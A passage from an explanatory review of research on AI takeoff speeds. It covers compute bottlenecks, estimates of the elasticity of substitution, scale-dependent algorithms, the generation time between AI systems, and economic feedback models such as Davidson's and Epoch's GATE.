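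Acceleration could also continue inside AI research without spreading to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, the skill of improving algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful across the economy. The feedback loop depends only on narrow capability. Suppose a one per cent rise in A speeds up the discovery of further improvements by 1.2 per cent, so A's growth accelerates, but also weakens the effect of further rises on broad capability by 0.3 per cent. The difference, 0.9, is below 1, so the growth of broad capability slows down even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

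AI could speed up only some kinds of research if it learned to optimise algorithms from plentiful, easily checked problems but had too little data to learn messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might bring rapid advances in software and mathematics but much slower progress in fields where answers are hard to check.

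Such an acceleration might not last if the next major advance in AI required the judgement these systems lacked. But it could also broaden suddenly. While trying to raise a benchmark score, a narrow system might find a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning as they work, which would remove much of the data shortage that had held back their other skills.

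## Computing power for experiments and training

Even if AI systems could do every research task, they would still need chips to test their ideas. Reasoning alone rarely settles whether a change to a model will help, so researchers test it by training a model with the change. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI systems doing research grows but the stock of chips doesn't, so the pace of research depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

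### How a fixed stock of chips limits research

Economists usually model this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [w E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, E is experimental compute, and L is cognitive labour, which now includes people and AI researchers. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^w L^(1−w).

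In this example, E, L and R are multiples of their starting levels, so all three begin at 1. The two inputs, E and L, have equal weights, and L grows while E stays at 1. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so labour's term shrinks towards zero and R approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows how much research effort rises.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
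|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

With ten times as much labour, σ hardly matters. With a thousand times as much, which is roughly what a leading developer's chips might support, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 16. These ceilings are lower than those in the task models at the same σ, because people whose tasks AI has taken over can move to the remaining tasks, while the experimental chips are all running experiments already. A company could switch some chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, which would raise the ceiling in proportion, but only until it had no more chips to switch.

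The ceiling is also sensitive to the weights. In Ho and Whitfill's figures, compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If w is two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at σ = 0.8 falls from 16 to 5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into Jones's equation and work out when progress keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ equals 1, extra labour counts for less, and with equal weights r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off at a ceiling, and acceleration can last only if ideas become easier to find as A rises. In that case a constant human staff would have been enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

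A hard takeoff could still happen under a ceiling. In the earlier illustration, β is 0.5 and software starts out improving threefold a year. If no effort is duplicated and labour becomes unlimited overnight, a 1,024-fold gain takes 56 years divided by the ceiling, which is 28 years at σ = 0.5, three and a half years at 0.8 and about 40 days at 0.9. For the gain to take a year or less, σ has to be above roughly 0.85. A 32-fold gain takes only six months at σ = 0.8.

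### Borrowing σ from factories

Epoch AI argued that any software intelligence explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold, based on an estimate that σ between labour and capital is about 0.7 in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to this argument. It gives a range of economic estimates equivalent to a σ of 0.45 to 0.87, with ceilings from just under 2 to about 100, but gives reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research.

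The estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. A takeoff might change that ratio by a factor of thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. And σ tends to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms gradually redesign production around whatever has become abundant. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That may be true, but they would still have to wait for experiments to show whether the new arrangement is better.

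Forethought's own range for σ, 0.83 to 1, comes mainly from a judgement about the most that extra researchers could speed up software progress if computing power stayed fixed. Trillions of superintelligent researchers working on today's chips could optimise every piece of code, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Forethought finds it implausible that this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that it would do so less than thirtyfold. A washing-machine factory has fewer such options because, unlike AI researchers, it can't learn much from small-scale versions of its product.

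This is a reasonable way to check whether a value of σ is plausible, but it doesn't measure σ. It assumes a maximum research speed and works back to the σ that would allow it, so a sceptic who expects a low maximum can reject the assumption, as Forethought acknowledges. With a thousand times the labour, research speeds up 10-fold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1. That difference could separate a takeoff of months from one of years, though Forethought plays down the differences within its range of σ during the early stages of an explosion. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

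### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024 and mostly from the first two, and looked at how each company's mix of researchers and compute changed as prices changed.

The method assumes that a company buys its research as cheaply as it can. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 2, the cheapest mix now has four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it has only 41 per cent more, because extra compute is a poor replacement for people. In general,

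log(compute per researcher) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

so σ is the slope of the line through the data. Whitfill and Wu estimate it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. With equal weights, a σ of 2.58 means that a thousand times the labour on fixed chips would raise research effort about 330-fold.

But a given amount of compute may support less research as models grow. A test on a model one-hundredth the size of the largest one needs far more compute today than in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore fit another version, which replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest training runs, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. They estimate σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers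 add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

The same spending data can suggest that compute easily replaces labor or that it doesn't, depending on whether the price is measured per unit of compute or per near-frontier experiment. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as buyers do when one input easily replaces another. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies that spend a growing share on something whose relative price is rising presumably can't replace it easily.

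The data can't show which version is right. The raw-compute version relies on somewhat better data, but adding training compute to the regression changes the slope drastically, which shouldn't happen if this version is correct. The near-frontier version has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect this version is meant to measure. It also puts the same training figure on both sides of the equation, so the version's very close fit to the data is little evidence for it.

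The ratio of experiment to training compute is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed as the companies grew, both estimates could be wrong.

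The raw-compute result is also less secure than its standard error implies. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, σ falls to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it moves σ from above 1 to below 1, and with equal weights it implies a ceiling of about 325. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because anything that makes researchers better at using compute could raise both their wages and the amount of compute they use. Whitfill and Wu tried to address this by replacing the companies' wages with local wages for skilled workers, and again found one σ far above 1 (2.77) and one close to zero (0.13). Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and would prefer an experiment that varied researchers and compute directly.

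### More research from each chip

Better software lets the same chips run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. Forethought points out that doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of experiments those chips can run on models of a given capability. If the experiments stay equally useful, each doubling of A doubles both inputs to research. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

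There is good evidence that experiments at a fixed level of capability get cheaper. The cost of matching GPT-2, for example, has fallen 700-fold. It is less clear how much researchers trying to improve a far more capable system could learn from another GPT-2. As Whitfill and Wu note, better algorithms raise the effective compute of experiments and of the largest training runs equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change.

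The number of useful experiments could easily grow with A, but less than proportionally. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies that number by 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually become the scarce input and research effort grows only as fast as they do, so progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1/s. This means r has to exceed 2 if s is 0.5, and no value of r is high enough if s is 0. Neither Forethought nor Whitfill and Wu estimate s, although whether the acceleration can last depends on it when σ is below 1.

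Forethought offers a historical argument that near-frontier experiments can't be essential. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but the usual estimates show no slowdown. This counts against a σ near zero, provided that those estimates measure the discovery of better algorithms.

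Doubling research taste, by choosing experiments better, would also double the ceiling. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. There is also some direct evidence that AI systems are getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of AI and human decisions, in which Claude models released in 2025 beat the human researchers half the time and the later Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time. But the survey answers are guesses, and the comparison doesn't measure how much compute better decisions save.

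Other results fit the apple-picking model, in which agents run out of improvements within their reach. METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, including chip costs. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. However, the test covered only one task, and later agents may get further before they level off.

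Forethought's last reply is that companies could move to kinds of research that need little compute. Developers can often improve a finished model by changing its instructions, training it briefly on new examples or building software that lets it use tools. The production function assumes that research is limited by its weakest link, whereas Forethought thinks that progress needs only one good approach. Each approach would have its own σ, and AI researchers would choose the one that compute limited least. That helps only until the approach stops producing gains, and improvements to a finished model could reach their limit well before improvements to the training of new ones.

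### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Even if AI researchers could discover better algorithms with hardly any experiments, those algorithms might need larger training runs than a fixed stock of chips allows. A high σ between labour and experimental compute would not remove this separate bottleneck.

The main evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without some of the period's main innovations and compared how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together improved it by a factor of 7.9, much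 less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

Much of the missing progress appears when models get bigger. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, it needed about one-eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a corrected rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach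 and colleagues can reconstruct. In training runs of about 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period.

The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and the result depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have scaled. The experiments also leave out better training data, which may be a large omission, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from data quality. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues may have undercounted the gains that depend on scale. They credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold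 and found that it grew with compute.

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what this could mean for takeoff. Let T be training compute and C be capability. The usual assumption is that C = A × T, so better algorithms always help. They compare this with

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Algorithms now help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them.

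| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The formulas give the same results in the first two rows, so those results can't distinguish them. In the third row, algorithms improve another tenfold while training compute stays the same, and under the extreme formula capability stays at T², or 10,000. Even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers couldn't raise it without more training compute. The better algorithm raises capability only in the last row, where training compute has grown as well. The benefit of better algorithms probably fades more gradually in practice, but the same dependence on training compute would slow a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock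 of chips.

Gains that depend on scale also make the historical record harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues describe a company that trains mixture-of-experts models with ever more compute without changing the algorithm. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. So the measured rate of progress could stay high even if researchers had discovered very little. This weakens Forethought's argument from the falling number of near-frontier experiments, because discovery might have slowed without the usual estimates showing it. Estimates of r that use the same record have the same problem.

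Forethought's notes argue that Gundlach and colleagues' findings could also mean that an explosion is more likely. If each increase in training scale makes new algorithms useful, researchers may have explored only a small part of what is possible on the largest current clusters. AI systems that can do this research could then make rapid progress without more chips if they arrived soon after a big expansion of training compute. Nobody knows how many useful algorithms remain unexplored at each scale, and past progress at smaller scales is a poor guide.

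### Small runs as a guide to large ones

Running smaller experiments is the most obvious way to save compute. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which Forethought takes as a sign that AI researchers might be able to skip many large experiments. This is evidence that small runs can predict how a known method will scale. Choosing between new methods is harder, because a method that looks mediocre in a small run may perform best in a large one.

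Small experiments can mislead researchers about large training runs. In 2020, researchers fitted a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and it recommended too little data for large runs. Chinchilla scaling corrected the rule, and later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models used to fit it. Data filtering can also mislead. Forethought's notes cite a paper which claims that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but does harm when it is plentiful.

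Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments are more encouraging, and suggest that careful comparisons across sizes may recover much of what a single small test misses. No single small run would have shown how valuable the transformer was, but a series of small runs at different sizes showed its advantage growing. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017, the researchers estimated a 77-fold advantage, not far from an earlier estimate of 60-fold. However, they already knew which design had won.

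Experiments that need less computing power would raise the limit on research, but a one-time saving wouldn't remove it. In the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from AI models a thousandth of the size multiplies the number of experiments by a thousand but leaves the condition for an intelligence explosion unchanged. For research to keep accelerating, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could learn from runs that are an ever smaller fraction of the largest one.

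None of this would help with an algorithm that needs a larger training run to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different algorithms. Companies that expected their computing power to keep growing had good reason to develop methods that work best at large scale, and they couldn't test methods meant for scales they hadn't reached. Without that growth, they might try to make better use of the training runs their chips allowed, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The roughly 20-fold gain in very small runs is a discouraging precedent, although the best-funded laboratories had little reason to work on such runs at the time.

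## The time needed to build each new generation

A better algorithm can't speed up AI research until someone has built a system that uses it. Developers have to design, train, test and deploy that system, and the old one keeps doing the research in the meantime. The standard feedback equation leaves out this delay. In the equation, an increase in A raises research effort instantly, so the loop compounds continuously however fast it is already going.

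Ord compares AI systems helping to build better AI systems to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, and the volume climbs in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the growth well enough. In AI research, a step may last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, which runs from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. He argues that generation time determines whether growth can reach infinity on a definite date, as the standard equation predicts whenever r is above 1.

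### Growth that accelerates forever

Even continuous growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. Ord's simplest example is

dA/dt = A log A

A's growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is faster than exponential. To find out whether A reaches infinity in a finite time, Ord adds up the time needed for every small gain. The time for each gain is its size divided by the speed of growth at that level, so the total is the integral of 1 ÷ (dA/dt) over A, from the starting level to infinity. If the total is finite, A becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity; otherwise A keeps growing but is finite at every date.

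The test is easier to follow in terms of how long each doubling of A takes. In the standard equation with r above 1, every doubling takes the same percentage less time than the one before, so the total time is finite. Under A log A, that percentage reduction gets smaller with each doubling. With natural logarithms and time in years, A takes 0.69 years to go from 2 to 4, another 0.41 to reach 8 and another 0.29 to reach 16, and for large n the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings cannot happen in a finite time. This is little comfort in practice, since A still reaches about 5 × 10^44 after five years.

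Ord thinks such an equation could apply if A counts AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. But he admits that duplicated effort, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily break the pattern. This kind of growth is a narrow special case among continuous equations, but it becomes much more common once each generation takes time to build.

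### Shortening the generations

If the generation time never changes, only a finite number of generations fits between any two dates. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains are. Ord proves that a singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, and A to grow without bound over those generations. Both conditions can hold even if the gain per generation never grows.

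Suppose each generation doubles A and the first takes three months. If the generation time stays at three months, A grows 16-fold a year. If each generation instead takes 10 per cent less time than the last, n generations take 30 × (1 − 0.9^n) months, so infinitely many fit into 30 months. If no generation can take less than one month, the first eleven still follow this shrinking schedule and take 20.6 months in total. After that, there are twelve generations a year and A grows exponentially, by a factor of about 4,096 a year.

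| Generation time | Growth in A after 12 months | After 24 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | 16-fold | 256-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 10% shorter each time | 16-fold | 32,768-fold | infinite |
| 10% shorter each time, minimum 1 month | 16-fold | 16,384-fold | 1,048,576-fold |

After two years, A is only one doubling lower with the floor than without it. Six months later, A has grown a millionfold with the floor but is infinite without it.

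A schedule with no singularity can be faster than one with a singularity for most of the time before the latter reaches infinity. If the generations take 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and A never becomes infinite. Yet thirty generations fit into the first year, and A grows a billionfold. Under the schedule that reaches infinity at 30 months, A grows only 16-fold in that year.

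In the computer-chip example, the designers run on the chips they improve, so each generation takes less time to build than the last. Ord reports that the computer scientist Hans Moravec found that chip speeds wouldn't have to grow exponentially for the build times of infinitely many generations to add up to a finite total. The total would be finite if the nth generation of machines were n² times as fast as the first, but not if it were only n times as fast.

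### How short a generation could get

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software around a model that helps it use tools and organise its work, in seconds. But Ord expects that an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold would soon stop making gains unless the underlying model also improved. He therefore thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI takes over the research, settle at a fast exponential rate once generations stop getting shorter, and level off as A nears its ceiling.

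Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, are more open to the possibility that each generation will take less time to build than the last. They accept that pretraining a leading model occupies large data centres for months, and that this could slow progress badly if each generation can build only a slightly better successor. However, they point out that developers can use part of any efficiency gain to finish training sooner. For example, if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month training run to about 20 days and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable system. If every run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could approach zero.

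Eth and Davidson add that the length of a training run is partly a commercial choice. In an explosion, a model that took months to train would be out of date on release, so developers would favour shorter runs. They could also improve finished models without retraining them. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, though they concede that such improvements might run out and that keeping r high might require long runs. Their example covers only training. Testing and deployment times would have to shrink at a similar pace, and a more efficient training algorithm does not guarantee that.

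Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates how much retraining delays acceleration. With his central inputs, and ignoring retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, developers also have to halve the training time, which they can do by devoting one more doubling of efficiency to it. The loop then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The delay is proportionally much larger in an extreme case where retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

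Davidson's spreadsheet model gives longer delays. It starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before A becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
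| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The 20 per cent figure assumes that training runs got shorter as AI gradually took over the research. In the spreadsheet, runs still last one to three months when full automation arrives. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle if automation arrives suddenly, and Davidson thinks an explosion would be unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs had already shortened or improvements that need no retraining were large.

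Some of the delay in the spreadsheet comes from having fewer chips for research, not from waiting. Half the chips go to retraining and half to research, whereas the version without retraining uses them all for research. The model also retrains one system continuously, so it has no minimum generation time. It can therefore still reach infinity, which would be impossible with a minimum.

### A fixed delay and a random date

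Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model the delay directly by making AI labour depend on the software level a fixed time ago, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the current level. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r. If r is above 1, growth still accelerates. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that rate, A would go from a thousand times its starting level to about a million times in 6.4 months, and to about a trillion times in another 6.4 months.

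The proof requires all the feedback to pass through the delay. It no longer applies if some improvements help researchers immediately, as a better prompt might. Eth and Davidson hope such improvements could get around long training runs, while Ord expects them to run out. It is not known whether they could sustain progress by themselves.

In the version without a delay, Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random, more often as A rises. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the model now gives a range of possible dates for the singularity. They take their exponents from Chan and colleagues and start with software doubling every 4.5 months. With these values, the smooth equation gives a singularity after 16.7 months. If each improvement raises A by 1 per cent, 90 per cent of the dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles A, that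 range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months, because the date depends heavily on when the first few improvements arrive.

Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts. Their λ is 1.40, which means that doubling research effort more than doubles progress. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the smooth equation would give about 23 months. Uncertainty about r matters even more. When they draw r from a range of plausible values and keep only those above 1, the median date is 17.3 months away, but 15 per cent are more than five years away.

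### How early anyone could tell

The same model shows how hard it would be to recognise an explosion early, even under favourable conditions. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees each improvement arrive, knows how often improvements came at the start, and only has to decide whether the rate is constant or rising by one known percentage per improvement. The table shows when the observer can decide with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

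| Effect of each improvement on A | Improvements needed | Average wait | Growth in A by then | Average time left before singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 10.1 months |
| Up 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 5.6 months |
| Doubles | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 1.7 months |
| Up tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000-fold | 0.3 months |

Many small improvements give a clear signal early, while a few large ones give it very late. A deployment delay would remove the date in the last column, so the growth in A is probably the better guide to how much warning people would get. Real observers would need more evidence because they see papers and model releases instead of the improvements themselves. Li and colleagues also suggest, without a proof, that not knowing the starting rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60 per cent.

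Waiting for a firm date doesn't help. If each improvement doubles A, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling, and its percentage uncertainty stays the same right up to the end. If a response takes twelve months to prepare and must have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time, it has to begin while doublings still take at least 5.6 months. In this illustration they take 4.5 months at the outset, so even a response begun then would fall short of 95 per cent.

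Ord argues that measurements can't settle whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on what happens at every later level of A. For example, if A grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the pattern continued, A would never become infinite. A shrinking doubling time isn't decisive either, since generations could be bringing larger gains without getting any shorter. He suggests requiring leading developers to report how long each generation takes to build. Time horizons are a poor substitute because they could become infinite if AI simply became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test.

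### A hard takeoff in steps

A modified version of the earlier illustration shows how much a fixed generation time slows a takeoff. Let λ and β both be 0.5, so r is 1, and let automation initially make research ten times as fast. With continuous feedback, a 1,024-fold gain took 7.6 months. Now suppose that AI researchers improve only when a new generation starts work, and that each new system can use every algorithm found by then.

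| Generation time | Gain per generation | Growth in A after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.6-fold | about 1,000-fold | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 1 year | 42-fold | 42-fold | about 1,800-fold |

If each generation takes three months to build, the thousandfold gain takes about a year instead of 7.6 months. There is no singularity and the growth rate never rises, but if a thousandfold gain is enough to go far beyond human level, this is close to a hard takeoff. If each generation takes a year, the same gain takes two years. Without the initial speed-up, the three-month delay would add only a few months to a process of 6.3 years.

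A longer generation time also makes each step larger. Ord warns that bigger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from harm done by intermediate systems. In the illustration, a year-long generation gives people more time to prepare, but the next system is 42 times as far along.

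## Revenue, chips and the wider economy

A new AI system can speed up work on the next one by earning money, even if it does no research itself. Its developer can spend the revenue on chips, training data and staff. Models of a software intelligence explosion leave this out because they hold the stock of chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop and describe two versions. Within one company, a better model brings in more revenue, which pays for a still better model. Across a whole economy, AI raises total output, and a richer economy can afford more chips, power stations and researchers.

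Suppose a new algorithm doubles the capability of a company's models, and each doubling of capability raises revenue by 41 per cent. The company spends the extra revenue on chips, so its computing power rises by 41 per cent and capability rises by the same proportion. That raises revenue by another 19 per cent, then 9 per cent, with each gain smaller than the last. Capability eventually levels off at four times where it started. If each doubling of capability also doubled revenue, every round would double capability again and growth would continue indefinitely.

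Each round of the loop takes time, because the company has to find customers, order chips and build a data centre. Investors can shorten the wait by paying before the revenue arrives. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year, but note that outside investment covers most of the companies' spending. The loop therefore depends on expected revenue for now, and it could stall if investors lost confidence, even if the models kept improving.

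A single AI company can also expand more easily than the whole industry, because it can buy more chips without raising their price much. If every AI company wants more chips at once, prices rise until manufacturers build new factories. One company's rapid growth is therefore weak evidence that the loop could run as fast worldwide.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, combines AI research, chip research and the economy in one simulation. It measures takeoff as the time from 20 per cent to full automation of cognitive tasks. That period ends roughly at human-level AI, which is where a hard or soft takeoff starts under the definition used so far.

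The model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that the AI at the end of the period would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the AI at the start, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If only human investment drove progress, he estimated that effective compute would initially grow about fivefold a year, then slow to about 2.5-fold once developers could no longer devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run. At the average rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years.

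The full simulation includes more of the obstacles to human investment, which lengthens the eight years to twelve. Letting AI take over tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy then shortens the period to five. Davidson also ran the simulation many times with inputs sampled from ranges and got a median of about three years. He and Houlden later used the same sampling method for software alone.

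| Percentile | Model, all cognitive tasks | Model, software and chip research tasks | Davidson's own estimate, all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 20 years |

In the model, takeoff takes longer for research tasks because these may be easier for AI than other work, in which case AI reaches the 20 per cent mark earlier. Davidson's own estimate is more spread out than the model's because he allowed for sudden advances, which the model can't represent, and for delays in training and deploying systems, which it leaves out.

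The economic loop contributes less to the fastest simulation runs than one might expect. Most runs that take less than a year combine a small capability gap with plenty of room to devote more of the world's existing chips to the largest training run, which is much quicker than making new chips. In others, AI already does much of the research when the measured period begins.

Davidson separately guessed that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year. His main reason was that AI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold, when software was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort made progress ten times as fast, the first doubling would take about five weeks. So although he had a model of the whole economy, he expected the abrupt part of the takeoff to come from software.

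Later work has replaced several of the model's assumptions. The model treats better software as equivalent to more computing power at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict. It has no generation time and leaves out training data, which Cunningham and colleagues include as something revenue can buy. Davidson and Houlden's simulation holds the stock of chips fixed instead of modeling investment. This makes sense for studying the first few months, but it can't show how many chips there will be by then.

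Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models investment more fully than Davidson did. Davidson assumed how quickly people would increase their spending, although economic growth could raise it further. *GATE* determines investment within the model and links it to a compute-based account of AI development and a model of task automation. It also includes adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly. For example, building two data centres in a rush costs more than building them one after the other, because contractors charge more and equipment runs short. These costs can make construction gradual even when everyone expects AI to be enormously profitable.

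If investors instead foresee the profits, they'll start building before AI can do the work, and more chips will be available when it can. *GATE* lets users set the inputs and compare such scenarios, so a fast or slow takeoff in the model is only as credible as those inputs.

### Research fields that help one another

Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let AI researchers run more experiments. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

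Software and chip technology can accelerate together even if growth in each would slow on its own. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in the level of software speeds up software discoveries by 0.9 per cent and chip discoveries by 0.2 per cent, while a 1 per cent rise in the level of chip technology speeds up chip discoveries by 0.9 per cent and software discoveries by 0.2 per cent. If chip technology stays fixed, software growth slows, because discoveries speed up by less than the level rises. If both levels rise by 1 per cent, discoveries in both fields speed up by 1.1 per cent and growth accelerates. This requires each field to help the other. If software helped chips but chips didn't help software, software growth would still slow, and chip growth would eventually slow too.

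Davidson and colleagues add a second, financial feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the other sectors makes output reach a singularity within six years.

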